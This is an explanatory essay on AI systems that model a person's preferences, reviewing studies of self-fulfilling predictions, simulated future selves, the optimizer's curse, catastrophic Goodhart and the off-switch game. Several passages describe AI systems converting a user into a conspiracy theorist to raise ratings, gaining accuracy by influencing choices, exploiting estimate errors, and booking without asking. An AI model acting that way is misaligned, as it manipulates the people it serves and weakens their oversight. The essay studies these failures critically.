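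Nobody has thought to ask Nadia about some choices. If her sister died and left two young children, Nadia might have to decide whether to raise them. She may never have considered this, so she may have no preference yet for a system to get right. A developer could test the system's predictions on other people who had faced the same decision, and find that 80% of those it gave an 80% chance of taking the children did so. That result would make 80% a sensible forecast for Nadia, but it wouldn't show that the system understood what she would care about when she had to decide. Predicting her evenings perfectly wouldn't show this either, because her reasons for choosing the gym or the sofa may have nothing to do with whether she would raise the children.

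## What happens when a reconstruction is acted on

A reconstruction can pass a sealed test and still fail when Nadia starts using it. In the test, she can't see the predictions, and a friend picks the questions. In use, she sees what the system predicts or recommends, which can change what she chooses and even what she wants. Instead of answering a friend's questions, the system also searches many options for the one it rates highest, which is often one it has overrated.

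### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, turned Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, into an experiment with real money. Participants could take only box B or both boxes, A and B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking only B. Participants knew this, but not what the AI had predicted or how accurate it was. In fact, the "AI" made no real predictions.

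Even so, 41 of 100 participants gave up the dollar and took only B, compared with 26 of 100 who believed that a random wheel had determined the contents. In a second study, with 601 people, the shares were 45% and 15.3%. Chatting with a language model beforehand made no clear difference. A third study used hypothetical situations, such as deciding whether to decline a job interview after another employer had predicted whether you would attend. People made the choice equivalent to taking only B 10.6% of the time with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. The effect therefore also occurs with human predictions.

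Naito and Shirado think that some participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted, but this explanation is probably incomplete. Participants in the second study expected the AI to be right only about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking only B would be worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 on average, and taking both boxes would be worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. Someone who treats her choice as evidence should take only B if she thinks the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, yet participants who took only B were no more confident in the AI than those who took both.

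In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. The share of predictions that came true rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the rise came from the two-box group. Box B was always empty for them, so they may simply have learned to take the guaranteed dollar. More surprisingly, 30.6% of them still took only box B in the final round.

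Whatever the reason, the AI's record improved without better information about anyone. The same could happen with a system that shows Nadia a prediction every afternoon that she will watch her series that evening. If she would otherwise have watched it on 60% of evenings, and reading the prediction raises this to 70%, the system gains ten percentage points of accuracy by influencing her. The developer could detect this by hiding the prediction on a random half of evenings.

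### Conversations with a simulated future self

A reconstruction can also influence someone by making one option easier to imagine. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 about an important decision they were unsure of, usually about education, work or where to live. Most then talked for about seven to ten minutes with one or more simulations of themselves 30 years older, each of whom had taken one of the options. Each simulation had the participant's aged face, their cloned voice, and memories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from their answers about their life and hopes. A control group thought the decision over alone.

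Among people who met a future self for each of their two options, 34.2% switched, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Another group also met a future self who had taken a third option, which the system had invented. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet herself as a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the 40 people in this group chose the third option, whereas one of the 37 in the control group moved to something other than their original two. People who met a single future self also switched to its option more often than the control group did. These differences fell just short of statistical significance, although the abstract describes them as significant.

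The third option may have been a real discovery for some of the eight. But the researchers had designed every future self to describe a life that turned out well, and nobody suggested a third option to the control group, so a written suggestion might have worked just as well. The study ended within the hour, before anyone could act on their decision or regret it. If a developer recorded the new choices as evidence of what these people wanted, the reconstruction would match those choices partly because it had helped produce them.

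### Which version of the person should judge

Most methods for training an AI on someone's preferences assume that those preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, instead let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. (It would also change without any AI, as when someone becomes a parent.)

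In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but seeing one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate each further one at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time each theory is shown, three theories are enough for a positive total (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100), so it will convert him even though he didn't want it to.

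The natural response is to let a different version of Bob judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. These five are the easiest to apply to Bob.

| Who judges | What the AI does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three turns | It ignores his original wishes once they are outvoted |
| Bob at the end | Converts him even if it has only one turn | It can earn approval by changing the judge |
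| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Bob as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | It can't aim to improve on how he would have developed anyway |
| Every Bob he could become, all of whom must agree | Leaves him alone | It may never be allowed to do anything |

Letting the original person judge doesn't always prevent influence either. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that maximises what the original Derek wanted will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he gets.

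Bob's ratings alone aren't enough to determine which influence is acceptable. If the AI were introducing him to opera, which he expects to hate but would come to love, his ratings could be the same, and many people would be glad that the AI persisted. So someone has to judge which changes of mind are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

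### Why the highest-rated option disappoints

A system that had no influence on Nadia could still choose badly for her. Suppose it estimates how much she would value each of 1,000 holidays. The true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same bell curve. The errors average zero, so the estimates are unbiased.

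The estimates have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because true values and errors vary equally, each makes up half of an estimate on average, so the winning holiday's true value is about 2.3.

| Number of options | Estimate for the winner | True value of the winner |
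|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people should expect this kind of disappointment whenever they pick the option with the highest estimate and take that estimate at face value. Nadia still does better with more options, but the estimate for her chosen holiday is twice the value she gets from it. This matters if she pays extra for the holiday or gives up something she already values. *Valuing Winners* (2026) presents three definitions of the exaggeration. One is the gap between the winning estimate and the winner's own true value, which is 2.3 here. Another is the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, which is about 1.3.

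An average accuracy score would not reveal any of this. The same system would put 75% of randomly chosen pairs of holidays in the right order, and its average error would be close to zero. But its estimate for the holiday it ranks first is 2.3 too high, and only about one holiday in ninety would be overestimated that much by chance. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about policies chosen with a statistical model, where optimising can exploit the remaining errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. A better test would check the options the system recommends as well as a random sample.

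Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to shrink uncertain estimates more. In the example, halving every estimate removes the exaggeration, but the same holiday still ranks first. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the system gives a familiar kind of holiday 2.5, with a typical error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar kind 3, with a typical error of 2. The corrected values are 2.5 / (1 + 0.5²) = 2.0 and 3 / (1 + 2²) = 0.6, so the familiar kind now ranks higher. The method requires a sensible starting expectation and a good estimate of the size of the errors. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the method, objected that it is often unclear where the starting expectation should come from.

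### Rare blunders and missing preferences

The bell curve is an optimistic assumption, because it makes huge errors extremely rare. Suppose that, on top of its ordinary errors, the system overrates one holiday in a thousand by 10, perhaps because it misses that a "lively" resort has a nightclub beneath the bedrooms. With 100 options, the true value of the top-rated holiday drops only from 1.8 to 1.6, because the list usually contains no such error. With 1,000 options, it drops from 2.3 to about 1.0, so searching ten times as many holidays now leads to a worse choice.

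Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens as a system optimises harder for estimated value. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If errors in the estimates are independent of true value and light-tailed, meaning very large errors are extremely rare, the true value of what the system picks keeps rising. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are more common, and true values are not heavy-tailed, the highest estimates end up consisting almost entirely of error. The system's pick is then no better on average than an option chosen without optimising.

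Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found results mostly consistent with light tails. That is only weakly reassuring for Nadia, since both models are old and neither was a model of one person. Errors are also unlikely to be independent of true value. A counterexample in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier online version of the work, shows why this matters. If a system is exactly right about every very good or very bad option but makes errors about mediocre ones, and those errors vary more than the true values do, nearly all of the very highest estimates will belong to mediocre options. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors have a thick enough tail, higher estimates among the top options can even go with lower true values.

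A preference that the system leaves out can do more damage than an error in one it includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. In one of their examples, adapted here to Nadia, she equally values her salary, her fitness, time with her father and time with friends. Each of the four has a score of at least 0, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The system knows only about salary and fitness.

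| | Salary and fitness, each | Father and friends, each | System's score | Nadia's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| When the spare resources run out | 5.8 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| When the system has finished | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Best for Nadia | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

At first the system can raise Nadia's salary and fitness without taking anything from the rest of her life. After that, every gain comes out of her time with her father and friends. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, everything missing from the objective ends at its minimum. One commentator on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found this unsurprising, because the model assumes that improving one thing always uses up resources that the others need. In real life, running with a friend might improve both Nadia's fitness and her friendship. But a system whose objective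 left out her friends would find such options only by accident. Testing it on her ordinary evenings might not reveal the omission, if few of the choices affected how much she saw her friends.

### Asking before acting

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building AI systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he co-wrote, shows how this could lead a robot to let a person switch it off. The same reasoning applies to a system that is about to book Nadia a holiday. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the holiday is worth 4 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −5:

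- Booking without asking is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because she would turn down a bad holiday.

If Nadia gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, asking is still worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 5, or about 1.5. But if the system is 95% sure that the holiday is good, booking it without asking is worth 3.55 and asking only 2.99. The system will then book without asking, even though it may be 95% sure only because it has overrated the holiday. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human sometimes makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The holiday example shows that a little uncertainty may not be enough to make a system ask.

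Stuart Armstrong objects that cooperative schemes of this kind assume the person already knows what she wants and only has to communicate it. Suppose a system asks Nadia what she really wants, and she says she is sure it's money. If the system assumes she knows, it has no reason to ask anything more and starts making her rich. If it assumes she has only partial preferences, formed in ordinary situations, it will ask about cases where money doesn't bring the things she associates with it, such as whether she would still want it if there were nothing to buy and everyone despised her. Armstrong accepts that the simpler assumption, that she knows, is harmless in many situations, but he worries about taking it to extremes.

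His alternative has limits too. If Nadia has no preference yet, a question may lead her to make one up, and the question's wording may affect which one. The system would then become more certain about a preference it had partly caused.

### Searching less and moving in small steps

Another remedy is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilization, choosing at random from options that seem good enough instead of taking the top one. If the system picked at random from its 100 highest-rated holidays out of 1,000, Nadia would get a true value of about 1.2, with or without the rare blunders. Taking the top-rated holiday would give her 2.3 without the blunders and about 1.0 with them. Quantilization is therefore better only if bad misunderstandings are common enough, which is hard to know in advance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)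 expects that making an AI optimise less strongly in general would reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile.

Developers can also penalise a system for straying from a trusted way of behaving. Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a system can raise its average score by choosing wildly overrated options so rarely that it incurs almost no penalty. According to the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved in 2025 that a stricter penalty limits the damage. But it keeps the system so close to the trusted behaviour that it is probably useful only where that behaviour is already good.

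Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of its reasons to influence people. An AI that planned only two steps ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait, which gets a click at once but loses the user's trust later.

If the system moves in small steps, Nadia has a chance to notice what its objective leaves out. In the example with her father and friends, she could stop the system when her total reached 19.7 and tell it to count her friendships too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, regular updates like this can keep making a person better off, even though no single objective includes everything the person values. They also consider a system that leaves alone whatever its objective doesn't mention. It would stop at 19.7 without her help, but it would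 need a way to detect that it was affecting her friendships.

Both methods depend on being able to stop in time. Nadia can cancel a hotel, but she may not get her old job back. Regular updates also don't protect people from the system's influence. If it has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will tell it at the next review that he wants more conspiracy theories.

### Overruling the system

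A right to override protects Nadia only from decisions she can see. If the system narrows 300 flats to three, she can reject all three and still never hear of the one she would have liked best. She could ask it to include a few flats picked at random, or to list its reasons for ruling flats out. That would take some of the time she hoped to save, but she could then discover that the system had dropped every flat without a parking space, even though she doesn't own a car.

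It can also be unclear which of two conflicting instructions should override the other. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant always obeys the latest instruction, her first one was pointless, but if it refuses, it holds her to a preference she may have given up for good reasons. Alice could have said at the start how she would be allowed to change her mind, for example by making the same request on two consecutive mornings. That would guard against a passing craving, but not against an assistant that had spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health.
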